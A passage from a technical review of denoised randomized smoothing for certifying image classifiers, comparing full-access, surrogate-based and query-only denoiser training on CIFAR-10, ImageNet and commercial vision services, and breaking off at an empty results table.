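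Choosing the best of many measurements also raises the result slightly, because some of the winners will be lucky on the test images. This favours the denoisers, because Salman and colleagues could choose among denoisers and training settings as well as noise levels, while Cohen and colleagues could choose only the noise level for the Gaussian-trained classifier.

The number of noisy copies, by contrast, favors the Gaussian-trained results. They used 100,000 copies per image instead of 10,000, which gives a slightly tighter lower bound on pA. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires about 98.2% of 10,000 copies to agree, or 97.9% of 100,000, and few images will fall between those two shares. The larger sample matters more near the maximum certifiable radius. At a radius of 0.75, at most 3 copies in 10,000 may disagree, compared with about 100 in 100,000, although a defender can avoid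 most of this problem by using a larger σ.

The number of test images matters more. The worked example in Salman, Sun and colleagues' published code certifies every twentieth image in the CIFAR-10 test set, 500 in all. If the summary table also uses 500 images, the gap between 56% and 59% is 15 images, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked whether the improvements were statistically significant, and the summary tables have no error bars.

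The two published sets of figures for the Gaussian-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet give a sense of how much such results normally vary. They differ by three points at radius 0.5 and by two at radius 1.0, where Cohen and colleagues reported 37% and Salman and colleagues' table gives 39%. The corresponding standard accuracies at radius 1.0 differ by five points. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the denoisers and the Gaussian-trained classifier is about as large as this variation, so the safest reading is that the two are close. On ImageNet, the gap is several times larger.

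### ImageNet: a much larger gap

STAB+MSE gave higher certified accuracy than MSE on ImageNet for all three ResNets at σ = 0.25. The repeated result makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the three comparisons share the same denoiser architecture. The best full-access results for ResNet-50 are again percentages, with standard accuracy in brackets:

| Radius | Denoiser and frozen ResNet-50 | Gaussian-trained ResNet-50 |
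|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 (67) | 62 (70) |
| 0.5 | 33 (60) | 52 (70) |
| 0.75 | 20 (60) | 45 (62) |
| 1.0 | 14 (38) | 39 (62) |
| 1.25 | 11 (38) | 34 (62) |
| 1.5 | 6 (38) | 29 (50) |

With the denoiser, the frozen classifier could be certified at radii where it had no certificates on its own. But relative to the Gaussian-trained classifier's certified accuracy, its certified accuracy fell from 81% at radius 0.25 to 36% at radius 1.0 and 21% at radius 1.5. Giving every image the same label would be right for only 0.1% of ImageNet images, so even the denoised classifier's 6% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 shows that it recognizes some images.

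Salman and colleagues also report that the gap widens as σ grows. The standard accuracies in the table fit this. With 10,000 copies, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires σ of at least 0.31, so the denoisers in the bottom three rows must have used a high σ, probably 0.5. Their standard accuracy is 38%, compared with 62% for the Gaussian-trained classifier that did best at radius 1.0. In the top two rows, where less noise is enough, the differences are 3 and 10 points.

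A likely reason is that the Gaussian-trained classifier only has to pick the most probable class, and it learns from millions of noisy examples which faint traces of the image are useful. The denoiser has to turn the same traces into an image that the frozen classifier will recognise, which gets harder as the noise increases and more original images could have produced the same input.

The gap to Gaussian-trained classifiers also grows with the size of the classifier. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Salman and colleagues noticed that it increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and worried that the method might not scale. The gap grows partly because large networks gain a lot from training on noise. At radius 0.5, Gaussian training reaches 36% certified accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 52% with a ResNet-50. The frozen ResNets all depend on the same fairly small denoiser, and a bigger classifier can't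 recover details that the denoiser has lost.

In principle, a frozen classifier could match the certified accuracy of a Gaussian-trained one. The denoiser could contain a complete Gaussian-trained classifier, use it to classify the noisy image, and return a stored photograph that the frozen classifier labels with the predicted class. The pipeline would then have the same certified accuracy as the Gaussian-trained classifier. This isn't practical, since the defender would have to train the robust classifier anyway, but it shows that the gap depends on the denoiser and its training.

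Salman and colleagues developed their ImageNet denoisers less thoroughly than their CIFAR-10 ones. They tried a single architecture, trained it for 25 epochs in all, and didn't test the objective that had worked best on CIFAR-10. The 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore what a standard 2020 denoiser achieved after moderate training, and is weak evidence of what a better denoiser could reach.

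### What the training costs

On CIFAR-10, training a denoiser from scratch with STAB took 9.8 hours, about nine times as long as both phases of STAB+MSE combined. Each noise level needs its own denoiser, so covering all four levels takes about 39 hours with STAB and 4.4 hours with STAB+MSE.

Running the ResNet-110 forwards and backwards increased the time for a CIFAR-10 epoch from about 31 seconds to 59. But most of STAB's extra training time comes from its 600 epochs.

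The 9.8 hours cover a single run. They exclude the experiments needed to find the schedule that worked best for STAB, which starts with Adam and switches to stochastic gradient descent. A defender with a different classifier or denoiser may have to repeat some of those experiments.

On ImageNet, the two phases of STAB+MSE together took about 180 to 200 GPU-hours for each noise level on Nvidia V100 GPUs. STAB from scratch would have taken much longer. At 7,620 seconds per epoch, 100 epochs through a ResNet-50 would take nearly nine days on four GPUs, and the 600 epochs used on CIFAR-10 would take 53 days. ImageNet would probably need fewer epochs because it has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but these experiments don't show how many.

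Comparing trained denoisers also takes a lot of compute. Certifying 500 images with 10,000 copies of each takes five million passes through the denoiser and the classifier, about as many as four epochs over the ImageNet training set. When a table reports the best of many configurations, the defender has to certify all of them to find the best one.

For a small dataset, STAB trains quickly enough that a defender with full access has little reason to avoid it. For ImageNet, STAB+MSE was the practical choice in 2020 because it achieved most of the improvement over the "no denoiser" baseline with a few days' computation.

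### True labels made little difference

Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers with the classification loss and got about the same results as with the stability loss. A defender can therefore use the classifier's own predictions instead of labelling the training images.

When the denoiser trains on the classifier's own training images, the two losses have nearly the same targets, so similar results are expected and the comparison is a weak test of whether labels matter in general. The classifier would make more mistakes on new photographs. A standard ResNet-50, for example, mislabels roughly a quarter of the ImageNet test images. Training the denoiser on new photographs could therefore give CLF an advantage, provided that the corrections it teaches carry over to images the denoiser hasn't seen. That would be difficult, because the denoiser would have to recognise from a noisy image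 that the classifier would misclassify the clean one.

STAB also has a practical advantage even when labels are available, because it directly trains the protected classifier to agree with the unprotected one. A company adding a denoiser to an existing service may want that agreement, including on images where customers have got used to a questionable answer.

### Worse pictures, better certificates

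Salman and colleagues' STAB+MSE denoiser, fine-tuned through a ResNet-18, gave better certification results than the MSE denoiser, even though it produced strange artifacts in an image of an elephant. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for an explanation.

The stability loss has no term for how the denoised images look, so the fine-tuned denoiser has probably learned some peculiarities of the ResNet-18 it trained with. Its images may therefore not help a different classifier, which matters to a defender who has to train with a surrogate model.

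A defender therefore shouldn't choose between denoisers by how their images look or by pixel error. The code from Salman and colleagues includes a quick check that measures the frozen classifier's accuracy on denoised noisy images. One noisy copy per image is enough for a rough answer, while certification uses 10,000.

This check can still mislead, because certified accuracy depends on how the errors are spread over the images. Suppose two denoisers both let the classifier label 80% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25. With the first, the classifier is right on 80% of the copies of every image, so each certified radius is about 0.21 and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is zero. With the second, it is right on every copy of 80% of the images and wrong on every copy of the rest, so certified accuracy is 80% at every radius up to the sampling ceiling of 0.80.

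The stability loss is also an average over noisy copies, so it has a milder form of the same weakness. It falls when the share of an image's copies classified correctly rises from 20% to 40%, even though the smoothed classifier will probably still abstain or give a wrong answer. It also falls when the share rises from 97% to 99%, which can decide whether the image has a certificate at radius 0.5. None of the three losses is designed for a particular radius, and Salman and colleagues controlled the balance between small and large radii only through σ.

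## When the classifier can only be queried, how well do surrogate models replace its gradients?

Surrogate models replaced the missing gradients almost completely on ImageNet but poorly on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues certified 31% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without using the gradients of the ResNet-50 they were defending, and 33% with them. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave 20% without gradients and 41% with them. A defender with query-only (black-box) access, such as a customer of a commercial vision service, can send images and read the answers but can't see the network.

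### What a query leaves out

The MSE loss doesn't involve the classifier, so the defender trains the same denoiser no matter how much they know about the classifier.

For each training image, the defender needs one query to get the clean image's label for the stability loss. If the service reports its probabilities, the defender can compute the loss with one more query, on the denoised image z. But training also needs the gradient ∂L/∂z, which ordinary vision services don't return. Computing it exactly requires the classifier's weights. Later researchers estimated the gradient from the classifier's answers alone, which takes many more queries.

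### Borrowing another classifier's gradients

Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on surrogate models, which are classifiers the defender has full access to. Each training step is an ordinary stability step in which a surrogate s replaces the hidden classifier, so the label comes from s(x) and the gradient flows back through s. The hidden classifier receives no denoised images until certification. The defender therefore relies on transfer, meaning that images that help the surrogate also help the hidden classifier.

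A short calculation shows when this works. Let g be the gradient of the hidden classifier's loss with respect to the pixels of z, and let g_s be the surrogate's. Write J for ∂z/∂θ, the effect of the denoiser's weights on its output. A step of size η on the surrogate moves the weights by −ηJᵀg_s. To a first approximation, the hidden classifier's loss then changes by

−η (Jᵀg) · (Jᵀg_s)

The hidden classifier's loss falls whenever this dot product is positive. The surrogate's gradient therefore only has to point in broadly the same direction as the hidden one after both have passed through the denoiser. If the two are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the step doesn't help the hidden classifier. Attackers have long relied on the same overlap when they make an adversarial image on their own model and use it against someone else's.

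The overlap can shrink as training goes on. Early steps fix faults that would trouble any classifier, such as leftover noise, but later steps can lower the surrogate's loss by exploiting details that only the surrogate responds to. A defender can't detect this from the surrogate's loss, which keeps falling, but can check progress by sending a few hundred denoised noisy images to the hidden classifier and counting how often its predictions match those for the clean images.

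Using several surrogates should slow this kind of overfitting. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part common to all classifiers and a part of its own. Averaging the gradients of K surrogates keeps the common part and, if the individual parts are independent, shrinks those parts by a factor of √K, or about 3.7 for 14 surrogates. Surrogates trained on the same images are not independent, so the benefit is smaller.

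### How many surrogates are enough?

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used 14 surrogates with different architectures, all trained in the standard way. They excluded ResNet-110 so that it could act as the hidden classifier. When they varied the number of surrogates, the denoiser trained from scratch with the stability loss (STAB) needed many of them, especially at high noise levels. With STAB+MSE, a single surrogate, Wide-ResNet-28-10, did about as well as all 14.

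The likely reason is that STAB+MSE starts from recognisable images, which most classifiers can label correctly to some extent, while STAB from scratch does not. With one surrogate, the denoiser can learn to produce any image that this network gives the required label, even though a second network may not. Each extra surrogate rules out some of the images that work for only one network.

More noise makes the problem worse for a similar reason. At low σ, the simplest way for the denoiser to get the target label from the surrogate is to restore the original image. At high σ, too little of the image survives, so the denoiser has to guess the label, and it can make a single classifier predict that guess in many ways without drawing the object. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that STAB needs more surrogates as σ grows.

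Using many surrogates also takes more computing time. Passing gradients through a ResNet-110 added about 28 seconds to each CIFAR-10 epoch. If each of the 14 surrogates added as much and every step used all of them, an epoch would take about seven minutes, and the 600 epochs of the full-access STAB runs would take about 70 hours for each noise level. A defender could avoid most of this by drawing one surrogate at random for each batch. Salman and colleagues' published code includes a separate training script for several surrogates. STAB+MSE is the obvious first choice for a defender without gradients because it needs only one surrogate and far fewer epochs.

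### What the denoisers achieved

The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius for a frozen ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a frozen ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All figures are percentages. The query-only columns also show standard accuracy in brackets.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, query-only | CIFAR-10, full access | ImageNet, query-only | ImageNet, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45 (81) | 56 | 48 (69) | 50 |
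| 0.5 | 20 (68) | 41 | 31 (56) | 33 |
| 0.75 | 15 (21) | 28 | 19 (56) | 20 |
| 1.0 | 13 (21) | 19 | 12 (34) | 14 |
| 1.25 | 11 (16) | 16 | 7 (34) | 11 |
| 1.5 | 10 (16) | 13 | 4 (30) | 6 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy is one or two points lower at most radii when the classifier can only be queried. This small drop is probably real, because the query-only result is lower at all six radii. A two-point difference at a single radius would be weak evidence, since it amounts to ten images if the table rests on 500 test images. The relative drop is larger at radius 1.25, where accuracy is 7% with query-only access and 11% with full access.

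On CIFAR-10, the query-only denoisers are useful only at small radii. They raise certified accuracy from 7% to 45% at radius 0.25 and from 3% to 20% at radius 0.5. Judging by its 81% standard accuracy, the best denoiser at radius 0.25 probably used σ = 0.12, the lowest noise level, since the Gaussian-trained classifier that does best at that radius has a standard accuracy of only 77%. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.12 cannot certify a radius above about 0.38. Certifying a radius of 0.5 therefore requires more noise, and certified accuracy drops by more than half.

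At radius 0.75 and above, the query-only pipeline's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is little better than the 10% that a constant answer would score. It is 15% at radius 0.75, with a standard accuracy of 21%, and exactly 10% at radius 1.5. About seven in ten of the images it classifies correctly have a certified radius of 0.75 or more, compared with fewer than half for the full-access pipeline. Few correct answers with large radii would be expected if the frozen classifier assigned most denoised images to one or two classes regardless of their content.

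Training with surrogates sometimes gave worse results than training without them. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the MSE denoiser, which uses no surrogate, had higher certified accuracy at small radii than the STAB denoiser trained with surrogates. A loss closer to the real goal therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, so a defender who can only query the classifier should also test an MSE denoiser.

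That comparison also requires queries. Salman and colleagues found their best configurations by certifying the hidden classifier itself, which takes about five million queries per configuration for 500 images. This is easy with a ResNet-110 on one's own machine, but few customers of a paid service could afford it. They would have to compare denoisers on much smaller samples and would sometimes pick the wrong one, so the query-only columns somewhat overstate the results they would get. In a later post about the method, Salman and colleagues singled out unknown classifiers as a target for further work.

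### Why the penalty is large on one dataset and small on the other

Any defender can train a denoiser with MSE alone, so losing the classifier's gradients can't lower certified accuracy by more than the gradients had added over MSE. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried all three training schemes in the query-only setting, including MSE alone. The table shows that the best query-only result at radius 0.5 was 20%, compared with 41% for full access. MSE alone therefore reached at most 20%, which means that gradients through the hidden classifier added at least 21 points and that the surrogates fell at least 21 points short of full access.

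The small penalty for using surrogates on ImageNet may partly mean that nobody had yet trained the strongest full-access denoiser there. No ImageNet denoiser was trained from scratch with STAB, so both columns come from schemes that take less compute. The best full-access denoisers used STAB+MSE, which transfers well from one surrogate. The CIFAR-10 full-access column includes STAB, the loss that gained most from gradients and transferred worst, so the two datasets compare different losses. If STAB from scratch improved the full-access results on ImageNet as much as on CIFAR-10, the penalty could grow.

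In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Salman and colleagues guessed that STAB+MSE produces stranger images because it makes the denoiser "more customized to the base classifier". They left this for future work, but the guess also predicts the order in which the losses suffered when a different classifier took over. The more a denoiser adapts to one classifier, the more it should lose in the switch, and STAB from scratch adapts most while MSE does not adapt at all.

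Image size may also matter. Larger images keep more of their content at the same σ, so training an ImageNet denoiser can focus more on restoring that content, and any classifier can use a restored image. This is a conjecture, and nobody has separated the effect of image size from that of the difference in losses.

The surrogates were similar to their targets on both datasets, so that similarity can't explain the contrast. On ImageNet, the surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, trained on the same 1.3 million labelled photographs as the hidden ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates were also trained on the same images as the hidden ResNet-110, and the Wide-ResNet belongs to the same broad family. Such networks probably have more similar gradients than two classifiers from different companies, so both sets of results come from an easier test of transfer, and a truly unknown classifier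 might do worse.

### Four commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues ran a harder test on four public services whose architectures and training data they did not know: Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon AWS, and Clarifai. They used 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set and 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25.

The services don't choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each returns a list of labels with scores, and the labels come from the provider's own vocabulary. The experiment treated the top label as the service's answer and ignored the rest. The steps for one image are as follows:

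1. Send the clean image to the service and record its top label.
2. Make 20 noisy copies, limit their pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, denoise them, send them, and take the most frequent top label as the guess.
3. Do the same with 100 fresh copies and count how many return the guessed label.
4. Compute the lower bound on pA and the radius as in CERTIFY, or abstain if the bound is below one half.
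5. Count the image as a success if the certified label matches the label from step 1.

The numbers 20 and 100 come from the example commands in *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the instructions published with the code. Limiting the pixel values in step 2 does not weaken the guarantee, because the limit is part of the function that the defender smooths.

Step 5 changes the meaning of certified accuracy. The code that Microsoft published for the test takes the service's label for the clean image as the "true" class, so the figures measure how often the protected service provably gives the same label as the unprotected one. If the service labels an elephant as a rhinoceros and keeps doing so under noise, the image counts as a success. This choice was practical because there is no simple way to match a provider's free-text labels with ImageNet's classes. It also suits customers who already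 trust the service on ordinary images.

Using only the top label makes certification harder when an image has more than one correct label. Suppose a service returns "elephant" for 60 of the 100 copies and "mammal" for the other 40. Both labels are correct, but at α = 0.001 CERTIFY needs at least 66 matching copies out of 100 to give any answer, so it abstains. If the service finds nothing to label in a denoised copy, Microsoft's script records "None", and that copy also counts against the correct label.

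On all four services, both denoisers gave better results than sending the noisy copies directly, and STAB+MSE matched or beat MSE. The surrogates for the ImageNet denoisers were public ResNets, so something the denoisers learned from these networks carried over to commercial models that the researchers had never seen. With 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point, and a result near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The advantage over no denoiser is therefore better supported than the ranking of STAB+MSE above MSE. The same ranking on the ImageNet ResNets gives that second finding some support, but the service results alone would not establish it.

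The samples were small because the services charge for queries. Testing 100 images at 120 queries each takes 12,000 queries for each combination of service and denoiser. Testing four services with MSE, STAB+MSE and no denoiser therefore takes 144,000 queries. With 10,000 copies per image, the total would have been about 12 million. Salman and colleagues saved every answer so that others could recompute the certificates without paying again, but testing a new denoiser requires paying for new queries.

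With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.375, and smaller radii are also harder to certify than with a larger sample. A radius of 0.25 requires 95 of 100 copies to match, but only about 88% of 1,000, and the minimum for any answer at all falls from 66% to 55%. Salman and colleagues repeated the Azure test with 1,000 copies and got better certificates. The improvement had more to do with the sample size than with Azure, so the other three services would very likely have gained in the same way. Using these certificates daily would mean paying for 1,000 or more queries per image.

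### When the provider changes the model

A certificate applies only to the classifier that answered the queries. A researcher with a local copy of a ResNet-50 can certify it once and rely on the result for years, but a customer of a vision service can't control when the provider replaces the network, and the old certificate doesn't cover the new one.

Providers often change their services silently. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested commercial services on the same datasets in April 2020 and April 2021 and found that changes in accuracy were common. Because the data stayed the same, the services must have changed. *HAPI* (2022) followed such services from 2020 to 2022 and found that many updates fix some errors and add others. About 10% of the predictions of Amazon's sentiment service on a set of film reviews changed, while its accuracy moved by only about one point. Speech-command services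 changed heavily, while facial-emotion services hardly changed. These findings don't concern general image labelling, so they show that silent changes happen but not how large they would be for the four services in the 2020 test.

A certificate can survive a small change to the classifier. If the old and new models disagree on a share ε of an image's denoised noisy copies, the share in the leading class falls by at most ε, so the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(pA − ε). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.95, the original radius is 0.41, and at least 0.26 remains if ε is 0.10. But the customer can't learn ε for a particular image without querying the new model on it, and an average disagreement of 10% across images could come almost entirely from one image in ten.

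How much a model update matters depends on how the customer uses the certificate. If she certifies each image as it arrives, the model only has to stay the same for the few minutes of querying. She then knows that the model running at the time would have given the same answer for every image within the radius. A certified accuracy measured in advance on test images is more fragile because it predicts performance on future images, so she has to repeat the whole measurement after an update.

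Some providers disclose which model version they use. Since the general release of version 3.2 of Azure's image service, callers can choose a model version, and Microsoft includes the version used in each response. The default is the latest model, so customers who don't set the version can lose their certificates without changing anything themselves.

Even a fixed version can be retired. The 2020 code calls version 2.1 of Azure's service, which Microsoft announced in *Updates Archives* (2023) that it would retire on 13 September 2026 and replace with version 3.2. The whole Image Analysis service is due to retire on 25 September 2028, and Microsoft lists its GPT models among the alternatives. A customer who moves to one of those would have to certify a very different kind of model, and a denoiser tuned on ResNets may not help it as much.

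### Do surrogates bring back the training that the method avoids?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper objected that its main promise was to make a classifier robust without retraining, yet they "still do this in the blackbox setting". Salman and colleagues replied that they only update the denoiser and never retrain the base classifier, whether they have full access to it or can only query it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's point about surrogates, since a defender who has to train 14 classifiers to protect one has not saved much work.

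The objection is weaker on ImageNet, where the surrogates were pretrained ResNets that anyone can download from PyTorch, so the defender trained no classifier. The denoisers for the commercial services came from the same ImageNet runs. The objection is stronger on CIFAR-10, because Salman and colleagues trained the surrogates themselves, but STAB+MSE reduces the number needed from 14 to one. A defender who wants no surrogate can use the MSE denoiser.

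A defender who has enough labelled images to train a good surrogate could instead train that same network on noisy images and certify it directly. This objection is strongest where no public model exists. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise reaches 52% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 31% for a hidden ResNet-50 protected by a denoiser trained on surrogates. Protecting the hidden classifier is worthwhile only if it has learned something that the defender's own network can't, for example because its provider trained it on far more data.

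Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, raise a different objection, that the defender must know the hidden model's type and function to choose a surrogate. They argue that someone without medical expertise would struggle to find a suitable surrogate for a diagnostic system. The hidden model can be reconstructed from its answers, but this takes a very large number of queries even for a task as simple as recognising handwritten digits. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) repeats the objection about the model's type and function.

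The vision-service test only partly answers this question, because ImageNet classifiers do nearly the same job as the four services. Salman and colleagues knew nothing about the services' networks, but they knew that all four label everyday photographs. Many kinds of medical scan have no comparable stock of public classifiers. A defender could still train an MSE denoiser on unlabelled scans, but would lose whatever a surrogate adds. Instead of using a surrogate, Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser on the hidden classifier's outputs.

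## Can the denoiser be trained from the classifier's own answers, without a surrogate?

Yes, but it takes billions of queries, and it has worked best on small images. Zhang and colleagues trained a denoiser for a hidden ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 using only the classifier's outputs. They certified 54.87% of test images at radius 0.25 and 35.50% at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues had reached 45% and 20% with surrogates. A defender who can't find a good surrogate, as might happen with a medical system, could in principle do the same if they had enough suitable images to query the classifier with.

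### The missing half of the gradient

Only one factor in the stability loss's gradient depends on the hidden classifier. This is ∂L/∂z, where z is the denoised image. The defender can compute the other factor, ∂z/∂θ, exactly from the denoiser and its weights θ. ∂L/∂z has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The denoiser has hundreds of thousands of weights, so measuring the effect of each one separately would take far more queries than estimating ∂L/∂z.

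Zhang and colleagues also avoid storing the large matrix ∂z/∂θ. They compute a vector a that approximates ∂L/∂z, hold it constant, and differentiate the number aᵀz with respect to θ. The result, (∂z/∂θ)ᵀa, is an estimate of the gradient they need, and ordinary training software computes it in one backward pass.

### Two ways to estimate it

A zeroth-order gradient estimate uses only the values of a function. The defender nudges the input and divides the change in the loss by the size of the nudge. If raising one pixel value by 0.005 moves the loss from 0.800 to 0.799, the slope for that pixel is about −0.2.

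The coordinate-wise estimate does this for every entry in turn:

ĝ = Σᵢ [(L(z + μeᵢ) − L(z))/μ] eᵢ, for i = 1, …, d

Here eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, μ is the step size (0.005 in these experiments) and d is the number of entries. The estimate is accurate but takes d queries, plus one for the unchanged image.

The random-direction estimate lets the defender choose the number of queries, q:

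ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ)(L(z + μuᵢ) − L(z)) uᵢ, for i = 1, …, q

Each uᵢ is a random vector of length 1. The gradient's component along uᵢ has on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length, and the factor d corrects for this. The estimate is then right on average, apart from a small error due to the step size, but any single estimate is noisy.

For a very small step μ, we can calculate the variance of this gradient estimate. If g is the true gradient, one random direction u gives the estimate d(uᵀg)u, whose expected squared length is d‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of its average, ‖g‖², leaves a variance of (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging q independent directions divides this variance by q, but shrinking μ doesn't remove it, as *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

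With 192 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the variance of the gradient estimate is 3,071/192, or about 16, times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is about four times as long as the gradient. Errors on different images partly cancel, so training can still make progress, but it needs smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues had to start this version at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³ to keep it stable. The coordinate-wise estimate would avoid the noise, but it needs 3,072 queries per image, or 154 million for one pass through the 50,000 training images.

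### Estimating 192 numbers instead of 3,072

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by placing an autoencoder between the denoiser and the frozen classifier. Its encoder network compresses the denoised image into a code of 192 numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. They adapted the idea from a 2019 attack by Tu and colleagues, which used a decoder to search for adversarial images in fewer dimensions.

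The defender knows the decoder's weights but treats the decoder as part of the hidden classifier. The defender then uses queries to measure how the loss responds to each of the 192 numbers, instead of each of the 3,072 pixel values. This is enough to train the denoiser and the encoder, but not the decoder. The classifier still receives full-size images, and the certificate covers the whole chain from denoiser to classifier.

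Training has two stages:

1. Train the autoencoder to reproduce clean images, using squared error and ordinary gradients. This takes no queries.
2. Freeze the decoder and train the denoiser and the encoder together through the classifier, estimating the gradient at the code from queries.

The second stage ran for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table shows its results with and without the autoencoder. The error column comes from the formula above, as a multiple of the gradient's squared length:

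| Estimate | Queries per image | Squared error | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, no autoencoder | 20 | 154 | 3.89% | 0.60% |
| Random directions, no autoencoder | 100 | 31 | 18.05% | 4.78% |
| Random directions, no autoencoder | 192 | 16 | 19.16% | 5.06% |
| Random directions, autoencoder | 20 | 9.6 | 29.57% | 17.85% |
| Random directions, autoencoder | 100 | 1.9 | 40.96% | 24.28% |
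| Random directions, autoencoder | 192 | 1.0 | 45.69% | 27.84% |
| Coordinate-wise, autoencoder | 192 | near 0 | 54.87% | 35.50% |

Certified accuracy rises each time the error falls. With the autoencoder, 20 queries per image gave better results than 192 without it. Even with 192 queries in 192 dimensions, random directions leave an error vector as long as the gradient itself, because some of them overlap and leave other directions uncovered. This error probably explains most of the nine-point gap between the last two rows.

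With exact gradients, the same pipeline reached 59.12% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 38.50% at radius 0.5, so estimating the gradient lowered certified accuracy by only three or four points.

### Did it really beat full access?

Zhang and colleagues reran Salman and colleagues' full-access method and got 51.74% at radius 0.25 and 30.22% at radius 0.5, both lower than their own query-only results. The query-only method may have done better with less information because its pipeline includes an autoencoder. With exact gradients, training the denoiser alone with the autoencoder frozen gave 55.61% at radius 0.25, and training the encoder as well raised this to 59.12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as an extra smoothing step. Training the encoder probably also helps by making the trainable network larger.

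The baseline is also uncertain. Salman and colleagues had published 56% and 41% for full access. Part of the difference arises because they picked the best σ for each radius, while Zhang and colleagues used one σ throughout. Zhang and colleagues report σ² = 0.25, or σ = 0.5, but they almost certainly meant σ = 0.25. Their Gaussian-trained classifier has a standard accuracy of 76.44%, which is close to the usual 77% at σ = 0.25 and far above the roughly 65% at σ = 0.5.

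A third set of figures comes from *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, in which Verma and colleagues reran both methods. At radius 0.25, full access got 53.31% and Zhang and colleagues' query-only method got 53.45%. At radius 0.5, full access was almost eight points ahead, with 40.89% against 33.21%. The safest conclusion is that the query-only method comes close to the 2020 full-access results at small radii.

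The query-only method's advantage over surrogates is better supported. With a single σ, it beat Salman and colleagues' surrogate figures of 45% and 20%, even though those are the best over several noise levels. When Verma and colleagues reran the surrogate method, they got 44.56% and 18.20%, close to the original figures and well below the query-only results in the same table.

### Starting from scratch or from a pixel-trained denoiser

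Zhang and colleagues also tried training the denoiser with the MSE loss first and then fine-tuning it with queries. This gave a certified accuracy of 42.61% at radius 0.25 and 26.26% at radius 0.5, roughly ten points below training from scratch. They think pretraining leaves the denoiser stuck in a poor local optimum.

The training schedules suggest a simpler explanation. Training from scratch lasted 600 epochs and started at a learning rate of 10⁻³. Fine-tuning lasted 200 epochs and started at a rate of 10⁻⁵ that fell tenfold every 40 epochs, so the denoiser could hardly change for most of the run. Salman and colleagues' full-access comparison on CIFAR-10 had the same weakness.

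### The query bill

Training on CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 images × 192 queries × 600 epochs, or about 5.8 billion queries. The baseline query for each image in each epoch adds 30 million. Certifying 500 test images takes five million queries, less than a thousandth of the training total.

In the paper's experiments, the "hidden" classifier ran on the researchers' own GPU, so they paid no query fees. An epoch took about 29 minutes, compared with about one minute with full access to the classifier, so 600 epochs took about 12 days. If a commercial service charged, for example, one dollar per thousand queries, the same training run would cost $5.8 million. The run takes about 40,000 times as many queries as Salman and colleagues' test of four commercial services.

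A smaller code would reduce the number of queries needed. With exact gradients, halving the code to 96 numbers lowered certified accuracy by only about one point at both radii. If that also holds for estimated gradients, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, 2.9 billion queries would be enough.

The method fails with far fewer queries. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, reran it on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 20 million queries, enough for only about two of the 600 epochs. It certified 12.92% of images at radius 0.25, little better than always giving the same answer. That figure is only a rough indication, because they also report 75% at this radius for a Gaussian-trained classifier, where other groups report about 60%, so their settings must differ in other ways. Their own defense uses its queries to train a surrogate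 that copies the hidden classifier.

### Labels alone are not enough

The stability loss needs the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. Zhang and colleagues say only that they send inputs to the classifier and receive "predicted outputs", and they don't discuss whether a label alone would be enough. Verma and colleagues say they use both the predicted labels and the softmax probabilities, which are the classifier's scores scaled to add up to 1.

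The estimate fails with labels alone because changing one number in the code by 0.005 almost never changes the predicted label. Rounded probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.8 and the slope of the loss along one coordinate is 0.1. Changing that coordinate by 0.005 then changes the loss by 0.0005 and the probability by 0.0004, which disappears if the service reports two decimal places.

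If a service returns only labels, a defender could estimate the probability by sending many randomly altered copies of an image and taking the share that receive the target label. But detecting a change of 0.0004 in a share near 0.8 would take on the order of a million copies for each coordinate, so a denoiser trained on surrogates or on pixels is the realistic choice.

### Larger images and a tighter bottleneck

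An autoencoder that keeps the code short has to discard more of a large image. Zhang and colleagues tested this on STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 images with few labelled examples, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder compresses an image 16-fold. On STL-10 the code has 576 numbers, a 48-fold compression, and on ImageNet it has 1,152, a 130-fold compression. The figures are certified accuracies:

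| Training of the denoiser | STL-10, radius 0.25 | STL-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet subset, radius 0.25 | ImageNet subset, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
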